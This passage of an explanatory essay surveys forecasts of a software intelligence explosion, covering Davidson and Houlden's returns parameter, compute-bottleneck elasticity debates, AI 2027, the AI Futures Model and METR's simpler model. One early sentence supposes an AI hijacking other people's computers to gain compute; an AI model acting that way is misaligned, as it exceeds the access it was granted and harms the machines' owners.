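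More money can speed this up only to a degree. New chips still take three months to manufacture, and then they need a building with enough electricity. A developer who reached parity tomorrow could fill sites already under construction, but a gigawatt data centre ordered in response would open about two years later. An AI that hijacked other people's computers would avoid paying for them, but it would still be limited to existing machines.

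The effect on the gap depends on how much hardware one human-level AI needs. The $60 billion of chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 is equivalent to two million H100s at $30,000 each. If an AI researcher working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100, those chips could run ten million of them, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. A developer with one per cent of those chips could run 100,000. In that case, the developer has its multiple on the first day, and how fast it can buy more chips hardly matters.

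Now suppose the first AI to match a researcher needs 100,000 H100s, perhaps because it reaches that level only by writing a great deal of text and checking it many times. A developer with a million H100s could run ten copies. If its hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about five years to reach a thousand. Buying compute would be a slow way to add copies, and the developer would do better to look for software that lets the same chips run more of them.

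## Models in which software improves while hardware stays fixed

A developer that cannot get more chips can still run more AI researchers on the chips it has if its software keeps getting more efficient. An intelligence explosion driven entirely by such gains is called a software intelligence explosion. The research group Forethought published two papers on the subject in 2025. In the first, Eth and Davidson argued that such an explosion was plausible. In the second, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast and how far it would go.

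Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff was the forerunner of both papers. It also covered research on chips, rising spending on compute, and AI that could do only part of the work. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of the most interesting questions it raised was how much more compute it takes to train an AI that can automate the whole economy than one that can automate a fifth of it. The 2025 models are narrower, since they start when AI can do all of AI research and allow no new hardware afterwards. Davidson and Houlden called the hardware assumption conservative because real developers would keep buying chips. The assumption is also useful in the dispute about parity, because any acceleration in these models does not depend on the compute-acquisition argument.

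### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

The models' results depend heavily on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so a field that has used 10,000 researcher-years needs another 10,000 to double it. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

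Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes twelve months. The next doubling requires twice as much work. But software doubled r times during the first, so 2^r times as many AI researchers are available, and the second doubling takes 12 × 2/2^r months. The table continues the series, in months.

| r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
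| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, much as in Yudkowsky's series, except that the chips stay the same. When r is 1, software improves exponentially. When r is 0.5, the number of AI researchers still grows, but the work gets harder faster than their number increases, so progress slows.

The series assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. Davidson and Houlden assumed much less. They allowed for duplicated work by supposing that doubling the number of researchers raises useful labour by a factor of only 2^0.6. Labour is also only half of what research needs, with compute for experiments making up the other half. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives an exponent, p, of 0.3, which means that twice as many researchers speed up progress by 23 per cent. Each doubling of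 software then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The value of p doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, but it makes either change gentler. At r = 2, each software doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last, compared with 71 per cent if there were no discount. Davidson and Houlden knew of no good evidence for the figure of 0.6, which lies between the exponents of 0.4 and 0.75 that *GATE* and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* use.

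### How Davidson and Houlden got r = 1.2

Their estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's measurements of image-recognition software and goes through five adjustments.

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also buys more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
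| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate at first.

The adjustments are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. The biggest one doubles r because a more capable AI is worth more than an extra copy. The evidence for it comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, r would already be below 1 in the row about new scales of hardware. As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimated r from efficiency gains alone and got between 1 and 2, but that estimate omits the three downward adjustments at the end of the table. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software fall on both sides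 of 1, with 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for solving logical formulas and 3.5 for problem solvers. The evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle.

### The size of the explosion

A model of an explosion also needs a starting speed and a stopping point. To estimate the starting speed, Davidson and Houlden used the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which 30 AIs replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The five researchers interviewed guessed, on average, that overall AI progress would be about five times faster, which means software progress would be about ten times faster if software accounts for half of the total. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the software figure came to 28. Davidson and Houlden's own formula gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers makes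 progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times faster, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, times faster. They chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

Davidson and Houlden estimated where software progress would stop by comparing AI with human learning. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, while a brain performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, so the AI could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched a person. People are probably far from the limit too, because a brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ seconds of experience, which is very little data by the standards of language models. From guesses like these, they put the limits of software between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. Training efficiency and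 compute together have recently improved about tenfold a year, so reaching those limits would take 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They admitted that gains this big would far exceed anything on record, since the largest that Epoch AI had found was a hundredfold improvement over three years.

They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
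|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model hardly changed the results. They thought thirty years of progress in one year was out of reach without a radically new kind of AI. Three years of progress in one year would still be a lot, since three years separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

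### How much depends on the multiple

The model's threshold is full automation, which comes later than the point at which one AI matches one researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of the same process, helps explain why full automation matters. In it, better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, plentiful AI labour on most of them cannot fully make up for scarce human labour on the rest.

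But full automation does not guarantee a fast explosion. The table shows the results of Davidson and Houlden's formula for different starting speeds and values of r, with their median figures for everything else. The calculation assumes, as theirs did, that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which here are 11 years of progress away. Each entry is the number of years' worth of AI progress in the first year after full automation.

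| r at the start | Software progress starts 2 times faster | 8 times faster | 32 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 3.6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In the central case, software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at about 11 times after five months, and returns to 8 times after nine. If it had stayed at 8 times, the year would have brought 4 years' worth of progress instead of 4.4. So nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump in labour, and AI improving AI adds only a tenth. This feedback produces most of the gain only when r is well above 1, and then the starting speed hardly matters.

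Now suppose that r = 1.2 and that automation replaces each researcher with just one equally good AI working at human speed. The world would look almost the same after AI research was fully automated. Software would double 4.2 times in the following year, compared with 4 times under human researchers, and progress would never exceed 1.33 times its old pace.

That case may be too pessimistic, because one-for-one replacement of researchers would probably come earlier, when software is further from its limits and r is higher. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version starting from the AI of 2025, with a median r of 1.7 and limits 14 years of progress away. If those values applied at the time of one-for-one replacement, the pace would double after about twenty months and reach ten times the original after a little over three years. So even a feedback loop that eventually becomes explosive would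 begin with a year or two of little apparent change, unless the developer can run many more AIs than it had researchers.

In the formula, the speed of AIs also counts for more than their number. To start out eight times as fast, progress would need about a thousand human-speed AIs for every researcher, or one AI per researcher thinking 64 times as fast. Yet better software would mainly increase the number of AIs. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Greenblatt that six years of progress might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking only four times as fast but also considerably more capable.

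### Whether researchers can do without more experiments

Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, enough AI researchers could speed up progress by any amount on a fixed stock of chips. Their critics expect the compute available for experiments to limit the speed-up.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input sets a limit that no amount of the other can overcome, much as in Amdahl's law. Davidson and Houlden assumed an elasticity of exactly 1.

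The table shows how much faster research goes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs start out equally important. The speedups are not reduced to account for duplicated work.

| Labour compared with today | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 900 times | 4.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |

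The elasticity hardly matters with ten times the labour, but it determines whether there is an explosion with a million times. The elasticity in the left-hand column is close to 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times faster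 if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Over longer periods, industries also find new methods that make use of whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might find such methods in weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't supply a better one. Forethought preferred an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because a ceiling below tenfold seemed implausible after conversations with AI researchers. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally today. With an elasticity of 0.71, that assumption gives a ceiling of about sixfold. The ceiling would be 32-fold if labour had three-quarters of the weight, and twofold if it had one quarter. Forethought tentatively estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a year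 and without new hardware.

### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at AI companies. They collected 27 observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

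Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of compute. It assumes that researchers need to run tests near the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such a test rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with researchers. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

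If the estimate of 2.58 is right, a software explosion is possible, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the true value is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one proportionally easier to find. Whitfill and Wu considered this condition fairly implausible, because under it human researchers with constant resources could have set off an explosion by themselves.

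Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If the first version was correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The second version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always one third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledged that the assumption could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

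Forethought also made another argument against the experiment-counting version. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that this supply can support has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. Researchers seem to learn a good deal from small tests. But they still have to check at full scale that the lessons carry over, and a thousand times as many ideas would create a long backlog of these checks.

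### A company with one week instead of a year

Greenblatt and Lifland approached the same question by imagining less labour instead of more. Their ordinary AI company has 4,000 employees who work for a year with ten million H100s. They compared it with a slow company that has only one week and 800 employees, none better than the ordinary company's median employee. The slow company gets the same total compute, all of it to use within that week.

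Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little. Greenblatt guessed that the ordinary company would match the slow company's week of work in at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Compared with the slow company, the ordinary one resembles an automated laboratory, because its staff are more numerous, better and 50 times as fast. If these advantages speed up progress at least tenfold on the same compute, a similar step from today's companies to automated ones should produce a similar speed-up. Anyone who expects automation to achieve little has to explain why more, better and faster labour would stop helping at just the level that human companies happen to have.

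This may be because companies chose that level when they balanced spending on staff against spending on chips. Such a company may lose a great deal when labour disappears but gain little when it becomes abundant. With an elasticity of 0.71 and equal weights, cutting labour 250-fold, as in the slow company, reduces progress 57-fold, while raising labour 2,500-fold, as in the automated company, increases progress only fivefold. A sceptic can therefore agree that the slow company would make very little progress and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

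Greenblatt and Lifland considered this objection and doubted that today's balance was special. The compute behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and research kept making progress throughout, so there seems to be no narrow range outside which one input becomes useless. They also noted that companies cannot pay for staff who think faster, so companies may be short of labour. Their reply is persuasive if research depends on raw compute, but much less so if it depends on near-frontier experiments, whose size grew along with the compute. The thought experiment's result therefore depends on the same question that divides Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The thought experiment is still useful because sceptics need to explain specifically what would hold back an automated company.

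### Erdil's slower course

One of the best-known sceptics is Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher and co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarised a November discussion between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

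Forethought's models cannot settle this disagreement, because they start at full automation. Erdil could accept all their numbers and apply them to the 2040s. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, partly agrees about the obstacle. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that current AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. A system that matches a researcher on a set task but cannot learn a job over several months has not yet automated research, no matter how many copies are running.

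Erdil also expects less from research, even after it is automated. The argument about manufacturing comes from a 2025 essay by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue more broadly that research explains little of economic growth. They estimate that private research and development accounts for about 10 per cent of growth in American productivity, and investment in physical capital for about 50 per cent. They add that even research depends on equipment and laboratories as well as people. They concluded that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

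This is a reasonable forecast of where the money will come from, but it is weak evidence about whether a software explosion can happen, because a company could make years of progress in AI software in a few months before any of it appeared in national productivity figures. The forecast is more relevant to the multiple at the start of the explosion, which will be smaller if serving customers pays better than research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists running AI researchers, experimenting and training new models as separate uses of compute, and a shortage of compute for any of them can weaken the feedback.

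The odds given by sceptics and believers differ less than those labels suggest. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 per cent was not huge and that either figure called for a plan.

### Smaller training runs and larger laboratories

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a fifth of the estimated total for Grok 4. So better models can come from smaller training runs, as a software explosion requires.

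If Kaplan is right, Davidson and Houlden were too cautious in attributing only half of AI progress to software. With hardware fixed, making software progress eight times faster makes overall AI progress four times faster if software's share is half, and six times faster if it is three-quarters.

Outsiders usually estimate that share by looking at finished models. Epoch AI, for instance, combines capability scores with the compute used in training and attributes to software any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. This method measures how much the software improved, but not how much compute its developers needed to find the improvements. If a laboratory ran thousands of experiments to find a way of training one model with less compute, the entire gain would count as software. In his own post, Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

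Some algorithmic gains also depend on growth in computing hardware. Davidson and Houlden compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every sixteen. Part of the faster rate may come from methods that work only on larger hardware, which researchers could not have found before that hardware existed. Those discoveries would stop if chips stayed fixed. This comparison is the reason for the cut in r from 3 to 1.7, but it may not hold for language models because it uses image recognition data from before 2021.

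Kaplan's figures weaken one form of the compute objection. If training runs for leading models no longer need to keep getting larger, a laboratory with a growing stock of chips can run more full-sized experiments each year, and Whitfill and Wu's assumption that this number stays constant fails for 2026. But those extra experiments may partly explain why algorithms improved so quickly. Nobody has yet seen how fast algorithms improve at a leading company when it has many more researchers but no more chips.

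## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a company close to that description. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, month by month until its AI far surpasses people at the end of 2027. OpenBrain's stock of chips grows only at the normal rate, while its automated researchers multiply into the hundreds of thousands.

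The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, but their medians were later. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives medians between 2028 and 2033 for the first milestone. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

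### Speed and price inside the definitions

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies" | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the thinking that AI research requires | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
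| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of thinking, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The first two definitions combine human-level ability with high speed and a low price. An AI that wrote code as well as the best human, but at human speed and for a million dollars a day, would not count as a superhuman coder. The scenario therefore gives no date for when one AI matches one researcher.

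The timelines forecast published with the scenario requires a superhuman coder to match a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. That is the same 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought described to its five interviewees, plus a gain in quality.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement, estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. People would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, though the forecast gives a 15 per cent chance that this step would need no further work. The coder would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast, and the researcher 25 times. If the speed-up grows at a constant percentage rate between the two, four years of human work takes about four months, which agrees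 with the forecast's median date of July 2027 for the researcher.

The next step would take people 19 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 2.3 to 380 years. The scenario allows three months for it, so research has to average 76 times the human pace. If the step needed 380 years of human work, it would take five years at that pace.

### Fifteen thousand times the labour

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is then only four times as fast as it would be without AI help. By June it is ten times as fast. In September, OpenBrain has a new model that is better at AI research than any person. It runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast.

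By October there are about 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed. In that month they do

330,000 × 57 / 12 = 1.57 million researcher-years of work.

If the leading AI companies now get 1,000 researcher-years of relevant work a year, October supplies more than 1,500 years' worth of their effort.

On the same assumption, the September workforce supplies 15,000 times as much labour but makes progress only 50 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a shortage of compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a similar figure of 39, because having 300 times as many researchers makes progress 5.5 times as fast and thinking 50 times as fast makes it another 7.1 times as fast. The higher quality of the AI researchers could account for the gap between 39 and 50.

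Overall AI progress accelerates less than algorithmic progress, because half of normal progress in the scenario comes from growth in compute, which doesn't speed up. In June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, but AI as a whole improves about five times as fast. By the same reasoning, September's 50-fold speedup in algorithms makes overall progress about 25 times as fast.

OpenBrain already has plenty of labour. In June it uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its AI and 25 per cent for experiments. Giving all its compute to the copies would multiply their number by 17 but leave none for testing their ideas. The compute-acquisition argument matters little in this scenario, since OpenBrain would want most of any extra chips for experiments.

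The AIs' speed and numbers also explain only part of the acceleration between March and September. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, those two factors would roughly double the pace of research, but in the scenario the pace rises more than twelvefold. Most of the remaining gain comes from AI learning research taste, the judgement needed to choose directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In June the best human researchers still supply some of that judgement, and research would slow by half without people. An AI that codes 30 times as fast as a human is well past the faster-than-human threshold, but in this scenario it doesn't produce an explosion until it can also do the rest of a researcher's job.

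Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* says that by the end of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI research runs 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, making a decade of progress every day or so. The essay criticizes the scenario for not specifying what activities this research consists of. That makes the largest speed-ups hard to assess, because a single slow activity could prevent them.

### Byrnes's objection to the researcher-years

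Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the scenario greatly overestimated the work needed to reach superintelligence. The work done in October alone would take a team of 100 top researchers nearly 16,000 years, and Byrnes asked what they would be doing every day. He expected superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI rather than from today's language models. He thought that once this new kind could do anything important, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps dozens or hundreds of person-years of research.

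One of the scenario's writers replied that the total overstates the useful work, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Before accounting for their faster thinking, the 330,000 copies might achieve no more than 100 researchers sped up fiftyfold. The copies also think 57 times faster than humans, so in October they would do about as much work as a team of 100 would do in 240 years. This discount for parallel work is equivalent to raising the number of researchers to the power 0.48, which is within the range that other models use. The copies would also have only one month's compute for all those years of thought, so they would spend much of their time perfecting each experiment and pursuing theories that came to nothing.

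The reply removes most of the apparent absurdity, but it doesn't show how much work superintelligence requires. The writer guessed at least thousands of person-years, probably many more, and put Byrnes's picture at about the 95th percentile for speed. Discounts for parallel work can also slow the explosion. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that these discounts could delay a singularity even after millions of virtual researchers take over research.

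If Byrnes's estimate is right, the gap after parity would matter less, but a single AI at human speed still wouldn't be enough. If developing superintelligence took 100 researcher-years, that AI would need a century. A thousand copies at 57 times human speed would do the same work in about 15 hours if they could divide it perfectly, but they would still have to train the new system afterward.

### The model that replaced the scenario's forecasts

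The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, published the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model combines the separate forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario into one simulation with three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself once human researchers are no longer needed.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. This means that if the company had it today, it could do as much coding alone, using up to 5 per cent of the company's compute, as the human coders would do without any AI. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which now has to match a research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best. It is allowed 1 per cent of the compute for research taste, on top of the 5 per cent for coding.

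These definitions no longer require 30 times human speed or 30 copies of each worker. A company could meet them with many slow copies or a few fast ones, as long as they fit the compute budget. The definitions describe parity between two workforces, which is much closer to ordinary human level than the scenario's milestones were.

But in the model's median case, human coders working with AI are already about 32 times as productive as they would be without it when the Automated Coder arrives. Because of the uneven progress that Millwood described, AIs that can finally do the hardest coding tasks are already far better than people at the others. On this model, a team of humans and AIs passes the faster-than-human threshold for coding before AI can replace the team.

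In the third stage, the model measures superhuman ability against the differences in ability between people. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median one. An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work.

In the model, compute grows at a slowing rate that the forecasters set in advance. The AI's owner can't buy more chips than planned if the AI succeeds, and AI doesn't improve chip design or manufacture. The AI Futures Project regards these limits as a reason to expect faster takeoffs than the model predicts. Lifland's version gave a 43 per cent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, and he raised it to 60 per cent, partly to allow for AI's effect on hardware and the wider economy. He raised the chance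 of a takeoff in less than a year only from 26 to 30 per cent, since new hardware takes time to build.

### Research taste and the length of takeoff

In the model, a fast takeoff usually depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Coding matters less and less, because a company with unlimited coders still has limited compute for experiments. The forecasters combine three estimates: how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's research taste improves as its training improves, and how quickly software research gets harder.

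The result is a number, b, which is the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. It leaves out further gains from compute and coding. A value below 1 means progress is accelerating, as does a value of r above 1 in Davidson and Houlden's model. In the old model b was about 0.7, and in the new one its median is 1.2. If the first doubling took three months, the first five would take about eight months in total with b at 0.7 and about 22 months with b at 1.2.

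In the median case, therefore, taste alone does not produce an explosion, though growing compute can still lead to superintelligence. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they shorten at least as quickly as in the old model. The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, which is fairly indirect evidence about research judgement.

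The simulations with early dates also tend to have fast takeoffs, because the same parameters make AI more useful both before and after it automates coding. Kokotajlo was unsure about this, because part of him expected a later takeoff to be extremely fast, since vast amounts of compute would have accumulated by then. This is the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg describe, and it has little weight in a model where the fastest takeoffs come early.

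The new model moved the central date for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The forecasters had not realised that the old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software's percentage growth would stay doubled forever. Solomonoff made the same assumption about hardware in 1985. The forecasters also found a bug in how the old model estimated AI's early contribution.

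### METR's model with eight parameters

The first stage originally depended on a trend from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trend tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time skilled people take to do them. The December model extended this "time horizon" until it reached a length that might correspond to an Automated Coder.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa criticised that method in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

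Kwa's own model has eight parameters and one main equation:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute, and β makes further improvements harder. People do only the tasks that AI cannot, so when f reaches 99 per cent, their effective labour is a hundred times larger. But with mid-range values α is only about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output about two and a half times.

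The automated share of AI research, f, rises with software efficiency and compute but never reaches 100 per cent, and the model leaves out research taste. These choices make a sudden explosion impossible unless compute or human labour grows explosively, and Kwa described several of them as deliberately conservative. Still, the median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. Kwa concluded that very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even if nothing like *AI 2027*'s takeoff happens. But his parameters are educated guesses, and the model cannot predict how fast AI would improve after replacing researchers completely.

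In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project largely accepted the point about time horizons, acknowledging that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

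That date depends heavily on the starting point. If AI made engineers only 4 per cent faster in August 2026, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives April 2030. All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured their existing views.

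The August version also simulates the training runs that turn better algorithms into a better AI. Including these runs made very fast takeoffs less likely, whereas training time had hardly affected Davidson and Houlden's results.

### From 2032 back to 2027

The group pushed its forecasts back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. The table gives medians unless otherwise stated. Its rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ.

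| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

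The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026). They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that level by November had been less than 4 per cent.

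When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the November estimate of 1.7, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Also requiring a match to an estimate of 1.2 for May made the date later, because simulations that match both figures usually have slower growth than those that match only November's. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates depend heavily on an estimate that METR itself considered uncertain, since it would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. A date in 2027 is plausible on these figures, but the range of dates across the methods extends well beyond the end of that year.

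*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions from people who had changed their forecasts and from many sceptics. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had argued for a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds*, now expected very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause.

In the November update, AI counts as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather keep only its AIs than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. If the estimated speed-up of 1.7 times is right, AI was already making progress 70 per cent faster before it reached that point. In *AI 2027*, the White House finds a speed-up of two or three times easy to dismiss. It takes the explosion seriously only in August 2027, when AI is making algorithmic progress 25 times as fast.

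## The thresholds AI companies have written into their safety frameworks

The largest AI developers have promised to act long before AI progress reaches 25 times its normal pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do when a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023 and counts twelve developers with such a policy. The policies began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

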